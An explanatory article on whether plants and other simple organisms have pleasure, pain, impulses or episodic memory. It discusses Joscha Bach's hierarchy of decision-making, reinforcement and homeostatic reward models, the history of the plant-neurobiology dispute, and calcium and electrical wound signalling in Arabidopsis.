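# Do plants and other simple organisms have pleasure, pain or impulses?

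## What are pleasure, pain, impulse and episodic memory in an organism without a brain?

Whether plants and other simple organisms have anything like pleasure, pain or impulses is a question for both biology and the philosophy of mind. "Simple organism" here means plants, bacteria, single-celled eukaryotes (free-living cells with a nucleus), slime moulds, and animals whose nervous system is very small or forms a loose net. All of them sense their surroundings and respond in ways that help keep them alive. Biologists disagree about how much more they have in common with animals that have brains. Part of the disagreement arises because words such as "pain" and "memory", which people first applied to themselves, can mean either the function of an internal state or an experience.

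### Bach's ladder

In 2016 the artist Ani Liu asked Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, how he would start to build an artificially intelligent plant. In a blog post that year, *How to build an artificially intelligent plant*, Bach briefly described what ordinary plants already have, to explain what a builder would have to add. He wrote that plants regulate themselves and "might" have something like pleasure and pain. He thought they were less likely to have impulses, and said they have no episodic memory and cannot represent goals. Bach speaks of levels in a hierarchy of decision-making systems, and each item on his list requires something that the one before it does not.

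Regulation, the lowest level, means keeping an internal quantity such as water content near a target by responding to deviations from it. A thermostat does this for a room by turning the heating on when the temperature falls below the setting and off when the room is warm again. It uses an error signal, which indicates a deviation from the target and changes the current response but has no lasting effect on the thermostat. Bach compares this level in plants to reflex arcs and to the regulating work of the brain stem in animals.

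A reinforcement signal has a longer reach. It reports how well things went and changes what the organism does in that situation later, as when a dog that got a biscuit for sitting sits more readily the next time. This is where Bach puts pleasure and pain: he describes them as signals that tell the plant whether its regulation is in order "or should be adjusted". The wording leaves a gap. If the plant adjusts only its present response, the signal is an error signal and the plant is no nearer to pleasure than the thermostat is. If it regulates differently from then on, the signal is reinforcement. (Bach gave the relation between needs and reward a mathematical form in MicroPsi, his computer model of motivation.)

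A need is a quantity that the organism must maintain, an urge is the internal signal that this quantity is low, and an impulse is a tendency to act that arises from a need and competes with other tendencies for control of behaviour. Someone still writing a letter well past lunchtime may have an impulse to eat and another to finish the letter, and can follow only one of them. A thermostat has no such conflict because it does only one thing. Bach doubts that plants have impulses "because they don't act a lot", an argument based on movement. A botanist could reply that plants act by growing, and that their possible actions compete because material used to grow one root cannot be used to grow another.

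Episodic memory is memory of a particular past event, including what happened, where and when. Remembering that you left your umbrella on the bus this morning is episodic memory, unlike knowing how to fold one. Bach uses the term more loosely, for a memory that would let plants "align their actions with previously observed patterns". Habit or simple training could also let them do this, so a plant might fit his description without remembering any event.

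The goal is at the top, and is an explicit representation of a state to reach or avoid, which the organism can use to plan. For example, a person who is not yet hungry may buy bread on Saturday because the shops are closed on Sunday. In Bach's example, a plant may take up more water when there is water around its roots and stop when it has enough, which he counts as an immediate response to a pattern of stimuli. If the plant had a goal, it could plan to visit a fountain when it expected to be dry. Bach also supposes that plants follow gradients, growing toward stronger light, and have no map of the room.

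This is an informal proposal by one author, Bach, who cites no experiments and hedges most heavily about pleasure and pain. The order of the rungs is also open to question. An animal could have inborn impulses to feed and to flee, and choose between them by a fixed rule, without ever learning from reward. Evidence that an organism lacks one rung therefore doesn't show that it lacks the next.

Bach made a broader claim in August 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*. He asks the listener to imagine that all the cells of a body, not only its neurons, send each other chemical signals and learn how to react to them. Plant cells could do the same, he says, so "plants probably have software running on them". He means a control system that links every part of the plant to every other part and produces coherent behaviour, though much more slowly than a nervous system does.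 He also describes forests as a "biological internet" and suggests a possible mechanism for telepathy, but calls these further ideas "completely speculative". In another talk, organism.earth's *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness*, he extends the claim about software to everything alive and jokingly names the position "cyber animism". Whether plants do more than regulate themselves would depend on the learning, which Bach asks his listener to imagine and does not demonstrate.

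### Functional and felt states

Bach equates pleasure and pain with reinforcement signals, which defines them by what they do. Many readers will object that pain is something that hurts. Both uses are workable if they are kept separate, and the term valence, meaning the positive or negative character of a state, helps with this. Valence is functional if it is defined by what the state does, such as making the organism withdraw now and keep away later, and felt if the organism experiences it. A state may function as pain without being felt, so the meaning of almost every claim about plants and simple animals depends on which kind of valence its author has in mind.

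Humans can respond to damage before they feel pain, or without feeling any. A person's hand pulls away from a hot stove before the burn hurts, because the reflex runs through the spinal cord and is faster than the route to the brain. Under general anaesthesia, a patient's heart may beat faster at the surgeon's first cut even though the patient feels nothing. Both responses are examples of nociception, which means detecting damage or threatened damage and responding to it, whether or not anything is felt.

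Physicians use the word "pain" for something felt. In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition for the first time since 1979, to "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. The association adds that pain and nociception differ, and that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. According to UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, the main change was to drop wording that had made pain depend on a person's ability to describe it. The association now notes that an animal unable to communicate may still be in pain. An organism's silence therefore does not rule out pain, but a signal from its wound does not establish it either.

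People can also be in pain without any damage to the body. The plant physiologist David Robinson and two colleagues made this point in a review that Nick (2021) summarises in *Sensitive or sentient*. They divide pain into five components: discriminative (roughly, where it hurts and how much), cognitive, affective, stress and fear, and physiological. A plant that reacts to a cut has something resembling the physiological component. Most people who ask whether the plant minds are asking about the affective component, the unpleasantness. Nick, a botanist, takes no side in this journal editorial. He suggests that everyone can agree that plants are sensitive, and then argue separately about whether they are sentient. Sentience is the capacity for felt states, particularly pleasure and pain.

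*Plant cognition after Darwin* (Pecere, 2026) recounts that in the eighteenth century the physiologist Albrecht von Haller distinguished irritability, meaning reaction without feeling, from sensation, which he located in the nerves. Alexander von Humboldt observed in 1793 that nobody had found nerves in plants, but he still thought that nobody had a sure criterion for deciding whether plants are sentient. In 1848 Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, credited plants with sensations and drives, though he conceded that he lacked the evidence to prove it.

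Sentience is also different from intelligence. Pecere quotes the plant physiologist Anthony Trewavas, who defines plant intelligence as "adaptively variable growth and development during the lifetime of the individual". By that definition, a plant that grows more roots where the soil is wetter is intelligent, whether or not it feels the drought. A newborn baby solves very few problems but plainly feels pain. In *Debunking a myth*, John Mallatt and colleagues complain that advocates of plant consciousness often use the same arguments for sentience and intelligence. The criticism is fair when someone offers clever behaviour as proof of feeling, but it doesn't apply to researchers who claim only that plants learn or choose.

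### The organisms

Plants sense light, gravity, touch and chemicals in many parts of the body and move mainly by growing unevenly. *The Not-So-Secret Life of Plants* (Galston and Slayman, 1979) reports that light or gravity can set up a voltage of 100 millivolts or more across a stem or root, while the growth hormone auxin shifts within the organ, which then bends. Some plants also move in quicker ways. The leaves of the tree *Samanea* open and close each day because cells at the leaf joint swell and shrink as potassium chloride moves in and out.

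A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* detects chemicals with receptor proteins, swims by rotating its flagella, and changes direction less often while the concentration of food is rising. *Paramecium*, a single-celled eukaryote, swims by beating the fine hairs on its surface. A bump at the front end reverses the beat, and it backs away. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, one very large cell with many nuclei, detects food and harmful substances at its edges and creeps by pumping its contents through a network of veins. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, senses touch and chemicals through a nerve net with no centre, and moves by stretching, contracting and bending. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* senses chemicals and touch, and crawls by sending bends down its body. Some biologists call the ring of nerve cells in its head a brain.

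Electrical signals do not distinguish which of these organisms have minds. Researchers have recorded action potentials, the brief voltage pulses familiar from nerves, in Venus flytraps, *Mimosa* and giant algae, and similar events in fungi. Nick points out that electrical phenomena arise wherever a membrane lets some ions through but not others, so a voltage change counts as a signal only if it functions as one for the organism.

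### A short history of the dispute

Distrust of the subject goes back to *The Secret Life of Plants*, a 1973 bestseller in which Peter Tompkins and Christopher Bird claimed that plants respond to human thoughts and to the deaths of other creatures. They relied heavily on Cleve Backster, a lie-detector specialist who had worked for the CIA. In 1966 Backster attached his electrodes to an office *Dracaena*, saw a curve like that of a person under emotional strain, and reported that the pen jumped when he merely thought of burning a leaf. He then built a device that dropped live brine shrimp into hot water at random moments while instruments recorded from three philodendrons in separate rooms. Adolph Hecht, writing in the Plant Science Bulletin (1974), reports that seven runs produced twenty-one charts, that eight were excluded for various reasons, and that Backster inferred a "primary perception"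 in plants from the other thirteen. Galston and Slayman argue that Backster went wrong at the very start, when he took a similarity between two traces in a single respect as a sign of emotion. At a meeting of American plant physiologists in June 1974, researchers described controlled attempts to reproduce his results, all of which had failed. Marcel Vogel, an IBM researcher who shared Backster's views, held that experimenters first needed empathy with the plant, a condition that would excuse any failure. Pecere writes that the affair left scientists with a bias against research on plant cognition.

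The subject came back under the name "plant neurobiology". Its supporters held a first symposium and founded a society in 2005. The following year Brenner, Stahlberg and colleagues (2006), in *Plant neurobiology*, described its aim as understanding how plants process information from their environment and coordinate their behaviour across the whole organism. Thirty-six botanists, including Galston and Slayman, signed a letter of protest, Alpi, Amrhein and colleagues (2007), *Plant neurobiology*. They accepted that plants have action potentials and substances resembling neurotransmitters, but found no evidence of neurons, synapses or a brain. They objected especially to comparing auxin with a neurotransmitter, since auxin travels from cell to cell over long distances and neurotransmitters do not. In 2009 the society became the Society of Plant Signaling and Behavior, by its own account to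 broaden its view and, according to Mongabay's *Are plants conscious* (2019), "in the face of criticism". The dispute then moved from anatomy to consciousness. Six of the eight authors of Taiz, Alkon and colleagues (2019), in *Plants neither possess nor require consciousness*, had signed the 2007 letter, and Taiz told Gizmodo that the press had not shown so much interest since *The Secret Life of Plants*. Trewavas complains in *Plant intelligence dux* that the letter's organisers offered only condemnation. Calvo, Raja and Segundo-Ortin (2024), in *Don't jump the gun quite yet*, also defend plant neurobiology, but agree with their critics that it needs stronger empirical evidence.

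## When does a regulating signal count as reward or punishment?

Bach's suggestion that plants might have something like pleasure and pain rests on the phrase "reinforcement signals". The phrase can cover signals that change the current response, signals that change the settings of the mechanism that responds, and signals that make an action more or less likely next time. Psychologists use "reward" and "punishment" only for the third kind.

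### Two thermostats and a rat

An ordinary thermostat uses only error signals, so it responds to a cold morning the same way after ten winters as it did in the first. In a house with heavy iron radiators, it overshoots every time because the radiators keep giving off heat after the boiler stops. A self-tuning thermostat measures the overshoot and stops the boiler a few minutes earlier the next morning. This measurement is a retuning signal because it changes the regulator itself. Acclimation in plants has a similar effect. Many plants that spend a few weeks in cold but frost-free weather can then survive a frost that would have killed them at the end of summer. But the cold triggers this change directly, and the plant need not detect whether its earlier responses to cold went well or badly.

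Food works as a reinforcement signal for a rat learning to press a lever. At first, the rat sniffs, grooms, climbs and occasionally happens to press the lever in its cage. If each press delivers a food pellet, the rat presses more often, whereas a shock would make it press less. If the experimenter then delivers the food for pulling a chain instead, the rat gradually stops pressing the lever and pulls the chain.

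There is no sharp line between retuning and reinforcement. When a thermostat overshoots by two degrees, the error, like a reward, reflects how well things went and changes later behaviour. But the thermostat has only one action to correct, and the direction of the error is enough to determine that it should stop sooner. With a food pellet, the rat must have tried pressing the lever before food can make pressing more frequent, and food could have done the same for some other movement. A device that tried settings at random and kept whichever worked best would fall somewhere in between. For an experiment on a plant, the practical test is whether changing which response brings a benefit changes which response the plant makes.

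### Selection is not reinforcement

Reinforcement changes an individual in response to what happened to it, and the change can reverse within its lifetime if the consequences reverse. Natural selection also favours what works, but it does so by changing the make-up of a population. Suppose that seedlings on a dry slope inherit different rooting depths, and that the shallow-rooted ones die. The next generation will root deeper on average, even though no seedling changed its rooting because of how things went for it.

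Natural selection can determine which events an organism finds rewarding. *Hedonic Value*, by Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, describes an earlier simulation in which a genetic algorithm, a program that copies and varies the better performers, evolved the values that artificial agents placed on the bodily effects of their actions. Only a small fraction of the agents behaved stably enough to pass their values on. Evolution may give an organism either a reward system or a fixed rule that works without one. A root that turns towards moisture is well adapted in either case, so the fit between its behaviour and its needs is not evidence that it has learned anything.

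### Needs, urges and pleasure in MicroPsi

Bach has been developing MicroPsi since 2003, starting from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory. He gives the basic formulas in a chapter of the conference volume edited by Bieger, Goertzel and Potapov (2015), *Artificial General Intelligence*. Each need has a current value, a target, and a critical extreme at which the system may stop working. The strength of the urge is the distance from the target:

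urge = |target − current value|

Urgency is that distance as a share of the whole distance between target and critical extreme:

urgency = |target − current value| / |target − critical extreme|

In a later version of the model, each need has a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully satisfied. The model squares the shortfall and multiplies it by a weight for the need's importance, so large deficits count disproportionately more than small ones.

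In Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, the agent gets a pleasure signal when one of these quantities moves towards its target and a displeasure signal when it moves away. (Bach calls displeasure "negative reinforcement", but psychologists use that term for strengthening an action by removing something unpleasant, as when a driver fastens the seat belt to stop the beeping. Displeasure that makes an action rarer is punishment.) The program links each signal to the current situation or action and strengthens the links to whatever came before. After enough repetitions, the agent has a chain of steps that ends in food or water.

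In Bach's model, an urge arises only when the body cannot meet a need automatically. His examples of automatic regulation are metabolism and transpiration to adjust body temperature. A leaf also cools itself by transpiration, which it controls by opening and closing its pores. By Bach's rule, a plant that keeps its temperature steady this way has a need but no urge, so there is nothing for a pleasure signal to follow. The model would apply only when the plant's automatic adjustments are not enough and it has to do something else.

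### A dry plant that gets some rain

For example, an artificial plant might have a single need, water, with a target of 1 and a weight of 1. Its water value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in a dry spell, then rises to 0.7 after rain. The simple 2015 formula gives the urge, and the change in value is the pleasure or displeasure signal.

| Moment | Water value | Urge (shortfall) | Signal from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
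| Before the dry spell | 0.8 | 0.2 | none yet |
| End of the dry spell | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| After the rain | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

After the rain the plant is still 0.3 short of water, and drier than it was at the start, yet the reward signal is positive. An error signal and a reward signal can therefore favour different responses at the same moment. The shortfall is a reason to do more of whatever gets water, while the rise is a reason to repeat what the plant has just done.

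Suppose two such plants can each grow a root to the left or to the right. Both happened to grow one on the right, and then water came. The first plant is a regulator with a fixed rule: the larger the shortfall, the more root it grows, on either side at random. It slows down when its water reaches 0.7, and when its water next falls to 0.4, it again picks a side at random. The second plant is a learner. For each side, it keeps a number that tracks how much reward growing there has brought when the plant was dry. Both numbers start at 0. After the rain, it moves the number for "right" halfway towards the reward of 0.3, to 0.15, and a second such success brings it to 0.225. In the next drought, it favours the right. To learn this way, the plant needs a way for the result to alter its later choices, and a trace of what it did that lasts until the water arrives, which may take days with a new root.

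An experimenter could look for this difference by bringing some plants up from 0.4 to 0.7 and others down from 0.9 to 0.7, then testing them all in the same later drought. To count as reward or punishment, the change would have to affect later choices in a way that depends on which action came before it. Sensitivity to change alone would not be enough, because many engineered controllers respond to how fast a quantity is changing, and swimming bacteria do something comparable when they follow a food gradient.

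MicroPsi also distinguishes a good change from a good condition. Bach computes the overall valence of a situation by adding pleasure signals to a baseline and subtracting displeasure and all active urges. With a baseline of 0, the plant's valence is −0.4 − 0.6 = −1.0 at the end of the dry spell. After the rain it is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the plant has received a reward without being in a positive state overall. A later version of the model adds a continuous pain signal for needs that are almost empty, starting in one example when the value falls to 0.1. This signal would persist through a long drought even if the plant's water level stayed the same. In this model, calling a dry plant "badly off" could therefore mean either that its water is falling or that it is low.

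### Reward as a shorter distance from the target

The neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, brought together two lines of research that had each left something out. Models of homeostasis, the biologist's word for regulation inside the body, explained how a deficit triggers a correction such as "go eat", though not how an animal learns to find food in an uncertain world. Models of reinforcement learning explained how animals come to gain more reward, but took it for granted what a reward is. Keramati and Gutkin treat the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity. Drive is the distance of that point from the target:

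D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present value of the first quantity, h₁* is its target, and m and n are numbers that shape the distance. The reward of an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. With m and n both equal to 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) state in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. (The 2014 paper gives this value as 1, which is right only if there is a single need.)

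For the artificial plant with its one need, straight-line distance yields the same rewards as before, −0.4 and +0.3. Keramati and Gutkin prefer n greater than m and both greater than 1, because the rewards then depend on how deprived the animal is. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for one need is the square of the shortfall. The rise from 0.4 to 0.7 then gives a reward of 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27, while an equal rise from 0.7 to 1.0 gives only 0.09. A second unmet need lowers the reward for meeting the first. If the plant is also short of light by 0.6 throughout, the rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives a reward of only about 0.14. Drinking past the target increases the distance again, so the reward turns negative. Similarly, Cos and colleagues write that people's pleasure in a meal fades as they fill up and sometimes turns into displeasure.

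Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward keeps its body as close to target as it can, provided that it discounts the future, giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Discounting is needed because each reward is one drive minus the next, so in an undiscounted sum the middle terms cancel and only the first and last drives remain. The artificial plant's rewards over its drought add up to −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. A plant that goes straight from 0.8 to 0.7 and stays there also gets −0.1, although it never came near wilting. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, the drought total falls to −0.4 + 0.27 = −0.13, while the other plant's total stays at −0.1.

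Learning of this kind lets an animal act before anything has gone wrong. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A regulator that responds only to current deviations could not have produced that rise, because there was no deviation to correct. The animals had learned that the cue predicted cooling, and their bodies compensated in advance. Their theory also predicts that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when it meets a cue for cold, whereas an older theory of anticipatory regulation allows only reflexes such as shivering.

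Not every regulator has a reward system. An observer can calculate the reduction in distance from the set point for a thermostat, or for a bucket that somebody is trying to keep full. For a plant to have reward in Keramati and Gutkin's sense, something in the plant must register that reduction, or a usable estimate of it, and change its later responses accordingly. They propose that animals estimate the reduction from taste and other sensations in the mouth, which come well before the nutrients are absorbed. They suggest that wrong estimates may help explain overeating.

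The drive-reduction idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull in the 1940s, and it has well-known exceptions. Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) list several in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*: people with anorexia do not want the food their bodies need, people who are not thirsty long for a favourite drink once they smell it, and some learning happens without a drive going down. Berto and colleagues therefore gave one version of a simulated robot a second source of reinforcement, a fixed amount of "pleasure" attached to each charging place. This changed what the robots learned, mainly in those that used energy slowly, but the robots disregarded it when their survival was at risk. The "pleasure" is only a number in a program, but the simulation shows that even a very simple agent can have a reward that does not measure a need.

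### What makes a state positive or negative?

A reinforcement signal is either positive or negative, but philosophers disagree about whether that sign is what makes pleasure good and pain bad. Timothy Schroeder's reward theory is mainly a theory of desire. It holds that an organism wants something, roughly, when perceiving or thinking of it drives the organism's reward learning. Schroeder explains pleasure as a representation that one's desires are being satisfied better than expected. On this account, a plant that wanted water would have to represent water in some way and learn from getting it. To be pleased by rain, it would also need an expectation. The learner described above compares each reward with a running estimate, which is only a crude expectation.

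One objection to tying pain to learning is that pain hurts whatever happens afterwards. A person who breaks a leg an hour before dying learns nothing useful from the pain but still suffers. A defender of the link can reply that the pain still comes from a system whose job is to drive learning, even if there is no time left to learn. That reply works for people, but not for an organism without such a system. Whether plants have one is disputed, and the conditioning experiments bear on that question.

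Evaluativists, among them the philosopher David Bain, hold that an unpleasant pain represents a disturbance in the body as bad for the person who has it. On this view, a signal that reliably follows a cut would not be enough for a plant to have unpleasant pain. The signal would also have to be capable of being wrong, and the plant would have to distinguish the presence of a cut from its being bad for the plant, perhaps by responding differently to the same cut when losing the leaf does it little harm. Critics object that if the badness lay wholly in the damage, it would be strange to want painkillers, which remove the pain and leave the damage.

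On the imperativist view, which Colin Klein has defended at length, pain has the content of a command, such as "protect this part of the body". This view seems the easiest for a plant to satisfy, since a hormone that makes leaf pores close could count as a command to close them. But a thermostat's signal to the boiler would then count as a command too. To exclude the thermostat, an imperativist can add that a command must go to something able to weigh it against other commands, as a person with a burnt hand may still hold on to a pan to save the dinner. A plant would then need competing impulses to qualify. The imperativist must also explain why some commands are unpleasant, since others, such as those on road signs, cause no pain.

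Work in neuroscience complicates all three views. Kent Berridge separates "liking", the reaction to a pleasant thing, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. After losing nearly all of their brain dopamine, they still lick their lips at sugar, but they no longer seek food and will starve beside it. Berridge puts the words in quotation marks because the reactions need not be conscious. Berto and colleagues use both words more loosely, with "wanting" meaning the drive to meet an unmet need. In a plant, growth towards water would be evidence at most of something like wanting. To show liking as well, a botanist would need a second measure, taken when the water arrives, that could change while the growth stayed the same. It is hard to say what plant response could serve as that measure, as lip-licking does in rats.

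### The weakest notion of valence

*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) sets a much lower standard, defining valence as any weighting of inputs or internal states towards approach or avoidance. Page proposes six basic operations that every adaptive system must perform, and he chose the candidates by asking whether an amoeba could do them, a rule of thumb from the psychologist Allen Gardner. Amoebae move towards nutrients and away from irritants, so they have valence by this definition. Page's examples are amoebae, fish, insects and mammals, but a shoot that bends towards light would also qualify.

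Page counts learning as a separate operation, Attune, and expects that an organism could lose one and keep the other. This is a reasonable challenge to Bach, who puts pleasure and pain at the level of reinforcement. An animal that avoided every poison by inborn disgust and never learned from them would still treat poison as bad. Page's notion also lets us compare species that share no organs.

Page's notion of valence makes it easy to answer yes for plants, though. He accepted only operations that are necessary for survival and recur across widely separate lineages, so finding valence in another surviving organism is unsurprising. He presents the theory as a working hypothesis. More seriously, the notion leaves out most of what people want to know when they ask about pleasure and pain: whether the organism learns from the outcome, whether it can weigh one good against another, and whether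 anything is better or worse from its own point of view. In Page's sense, the artificial plant that repeats its fixed rule in every drought has just as much valence as the one that learns to grow its roots to the right.

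## Is what happens in a wounded plant pain?

When a caterpillar bites a leaf, the chemistry of other leaves on the plant changes within minutes. Botanists understand this process best in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed of the cabbage family and a standard laboratory plant. The plant detects damage and responds to it, so this is nociception. Those who suspect it is also pain point out that the signals resemble those in nerves, and that anaesthetics stop some plants from responding.

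### From the bite to the other leaves

In *Glutamate triggers long-distance, calcium-based plant defense signaling*, Toyota, Spencer and colleagues (2018) filmed the first steps of a plant's response to wounding. They used *Arabidopsis* plants that produce a protein which fluoresces in the presence of calcium. Cells normally keep very little free calcium inside them, and many kinds of cell use a rise in it as an internal signal. When the plants were bitten by caterpillars, cut with scissors or crushed, a glow spread from the wound to other leaves. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Blazes of light reveal how plants signal danger long distances*, the glow travelled at about one millimetre per second and reached other leaves within a couple of minutes. Defence hormones rose there a few minutes later.

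Toyota and colleagues identified the trigger as glutamate, an amino acid that neurons in the brain release to excite one another. In a wounded leaf, it leaks from broken cells into the spaces around living ones, where it opens glutamate receptor-like (GLR) channels in their membranes and lets calcium in. A drop of concentrated glutamate on a cut leaf set off the wave, but the wave did not spread in mutants without two of the channels, GLR3.3 and GLR3.6.

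*Wide-Field, Real-Time Imaging of Local and Systemic Wound Signals in Arabidopsis* (Uemura, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and gives timings from individual plants. Each plant first spends about half an hour in the dark under the microscope, because a change in humidity alone can raise its calcium. It then gets five minutes to adjust to the microscope's blue light, which can also raise calcium. When the experimenters cut the stalk of leaf 1, the oldest, glutamate rose around the cut within 2 seconds. Calcium had risen along the veins near the cut by 40 seconds, and in leaves 3 and 6 by 80 seconds. In leaf 6 it peaked at about 100 seconds and stayed high for more than ten minutes. Along one short stretch of that leaf the wave moved at only 0.15 millimetres per second, so it does not travel at one millimetre per second everywhere in the plant. The glutamate spread through nearby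 veins but did not show up in the distant leaves.

An electrical signal called a "slow wave potential" travels with the calcium. The inside of a plant cell is normally negative compared with the outside, and during the signal the cells along a vein lose much of that voltage for about two minutes. The calcium and the voltage change both help switch on jasmonate, a hormone that activates defence genes and so raises the level of noxious chemicals in the leaf. The defence is stronger when the loss of voltage lasts longer.

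### What travels through the veins?

More than a century ago, the botanist Ricca used heat to kill a stretch of leaf stalk in *Mimosa*, the sensitive plant, and then burned the tip of the leaf. Leaves beyond the dead stretch still moved. Living cells could not have relayed a signal across dead tissue, so Ricca concluded that a substance had travelled in the sap. Gao, Jimenez-Sandoval and colleagues repeated part of this experiment in *Arabidopsis*, scalding the stalk with boiling water, and the slow wave still passed through it (*Ricca’s factors as mobile proteinaceous effectors of electrical signaling*, 2023).

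They also cut through a leaf stalk in steps of a tenth of a millimetre. Cuts to either side of the main vein often produced brief voltage changes in the damaged leaf, but only a cut through the vein sent a slow electrical wave to a distant leaf. The vein contains the xylem, the pipes that carry water up from the roots. This water is under tension, so when a bite breaks the pipes, they can suck in whatever has leaked from the wound. A fluorescent dye that entered at the cut reached the distant leaf about as fast as the electrical signal. Shading that leaf, which slows the flow of water into it, slowed the dye and the signal.

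To find the substance, Gao and colleagues fed extracts of crushed leaf through a scalded stalk and watched for a slow wave in another leaf. Boiling a diluted extract destroyed its effect, though they had expected a small molecule that would survive heat. Purification led them to TGG1, an enzyme that breaks down glucosinolates, the compounds that give mustard its bite. An intact plant stores the enzyme and the glucosinolates in separate cells, and a caterpillar mixes them by chewing. TGG1 and a close relative, TGG2, then flow through the xylem and break down more glucosinolates on the way. The short-lived products disturb the voltage of the cells they pass. When caterpillars of the large white butterfly fed on leaf 8, all 35 normal plants produced a typical slow wave in leaf 13. Of 37 mutants without the two enzymes, 21 produced no wave and 16 produced a weakened one. A gene that marks the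 start of jasmonate defences also did not respond strongly in the mutants' leaf 13.

Bellandi, Papp and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion and bulk flow of amino acids mediate calcium waves in plants*, reached a similar conclusion about the calcium wave. They cut seedling leaves either dry or under a drop of water. The wave travelled faster and further from the wet cuts, as expected if water drawn into the veins was carrying something along. Outside the veins it started at only 7.5 thousandths of a millimetre per second and slowed as it spread, as a diffusing substance does. Wounding still produced normal waves in mutants that lacked proteins essential to the relay proposed by a rival theory, in which a rise of calcium in one cell triggers the release of calcium in the next.

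Glutamate is probably only one of several messengers. Gao and colleagues found that TGG1 had no electrical effect in plants without GLR3.6, whereas the effect of glutamate depended mostly on GLR3.3. *Arabidopsis* also responds to glutathione, a small molecule that most cells contain. *Glutathione triggers leaf-to-leaf, calcium-based plant defense signaling* describes a mutant with too little glutathione that signals damage poorly even though it has a great deal of glutamate. *Chloride, glutathiones, and insect-derived elicitors introduced into the xylem trigger electrical signaling* adds chloride and substances from insects to the list of triggers. TGG1 cannot be the messenger in most plants, since glucosinolates occur mainly in the cabbage family and its relatives, while slow wave potentials are widespread among flowering plants. Bellandi and colleagues found that calcium waves alone could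 not start all the defences in distant leaves.

### The plant's alarm beside an animal's

When someone steps on a nail, the endings of specialised nerve cells called nociceptors fire. Impulses travel along the cells' fibres to the spinal cord, where other neurons relay them to the brain. The brain can also send signals back down that strengthen or weaken this relay.

Plants have no obvious counterpart to the nociceptor. David Robinson, Jon Mallatt and Andreas Draguhn, whose review Nick summarises, accept that plants have some ion channels like those in animal nociceptors, but know of no plant cell that specialises in detecting damage. Nociceptors also mostly don't respond to gentle touch, whereas in *Arabidopsis*, Bellandi and colleagues set off a local calcium wave by touch alone, and it spread much like the wave from a wound. The slow wave potential is a better match because only severe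 damage starts one. It seems to be selective because the messengers get into the xylem only when something breaks the vein.

The two systems also differ in how the signal travels. A nerve fibre regenerates its impulse at every point, so the impulse arrives at full strength. The slow wave weakens with distance. *Debunking a myth*, which calls such signals the closest thing in plants to an animal's nociceptive signals, puts their speed at about one millimetre per second, against half a metre to two metres per second in the slow pain fibres of humans. At the plant's speed, the signal from a stubbed toe would need nearly half an hour to reach an adult's head. (The same paper says that these signals travel in the phloem, the tissue that carries sugars. Gao and colleagues' later experiments show that the xylem has a large part in them too.)

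Slowness is weak evidence against pain. A warning that takes a minute may be quick enough for an organism that defends itself by making chemicals, and Nick notes that plants respond mostly through growth and development, which happen on a different timescale from animal movement. Stronger evidence is that a plant needs between ten minutes and several hours before it can produce another slow wave. Pain in a sprained ankle rises and falls with each step, which helps the walker adjust how they put the foot down. A signal that can't repeat for at least ten minutes could not guide behaviour that closely.

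In an animal, signals from different parts of the body meet in the spinal cord and brain, where an injury to the foot can compete with hunger or fear. Researchers have found no place in *Arabidopsis* where wound signals meet in this way. The signals follow vein connections, so a wound to leaf 8 produces a slow wave in leaf 13 but none in leaf 9, which has no direct vein connection to leaf 8. Some plant neurobiologists have proposed a command centre in the root. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, traces the idea back to Charles Darwin, who compared the root tip to the brain of a lower animal. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a dye that entered at a cut leaf stalk did not appear to move down towards the roots. Another signal might still reach them through the phloem, but the proposal needs evidence that the root collects wound signals and uses them.

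The brain's control over pain signals is harder to compare with what happens in plants. A footballer who breaks a toe may notice it only after the match, partly because the brain can weaken the signal in the spinal cord. Plants can also turn down their response to a wound. Nick mentions that methyl salicylate, which plants produce, counteracts jasmonate. But substances in living things often counteract each other, as insulin and glucagon do in human blood, and nobody considers this control by a mind. The resemblance would be closer if a plant weakened its wound signals when something more urgent, such as severe drought, was happening elsewhere in its body.

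Some of the similarities between the two systems exist because the plant's GLR channels and the glutamate receptors in a human brain descend from a common ancestor. *Rapid movements in plants* reports that both open when a small molecule attaches from outside, but that the plant channels respond to a much wider range of molecules. Glutamate may not be the best fit for some of them. *Why did glutamate, GABA, and melatonin become intercellular signalling molecules in plants?* cites evidence that GLR3.3 binds other amino acids more tightly. Plants also use GLR channels to guide pollen tubes and to adjust the pores in their leaves, so the presence of these channels is no more a sign of pain than the presence of calcium is.

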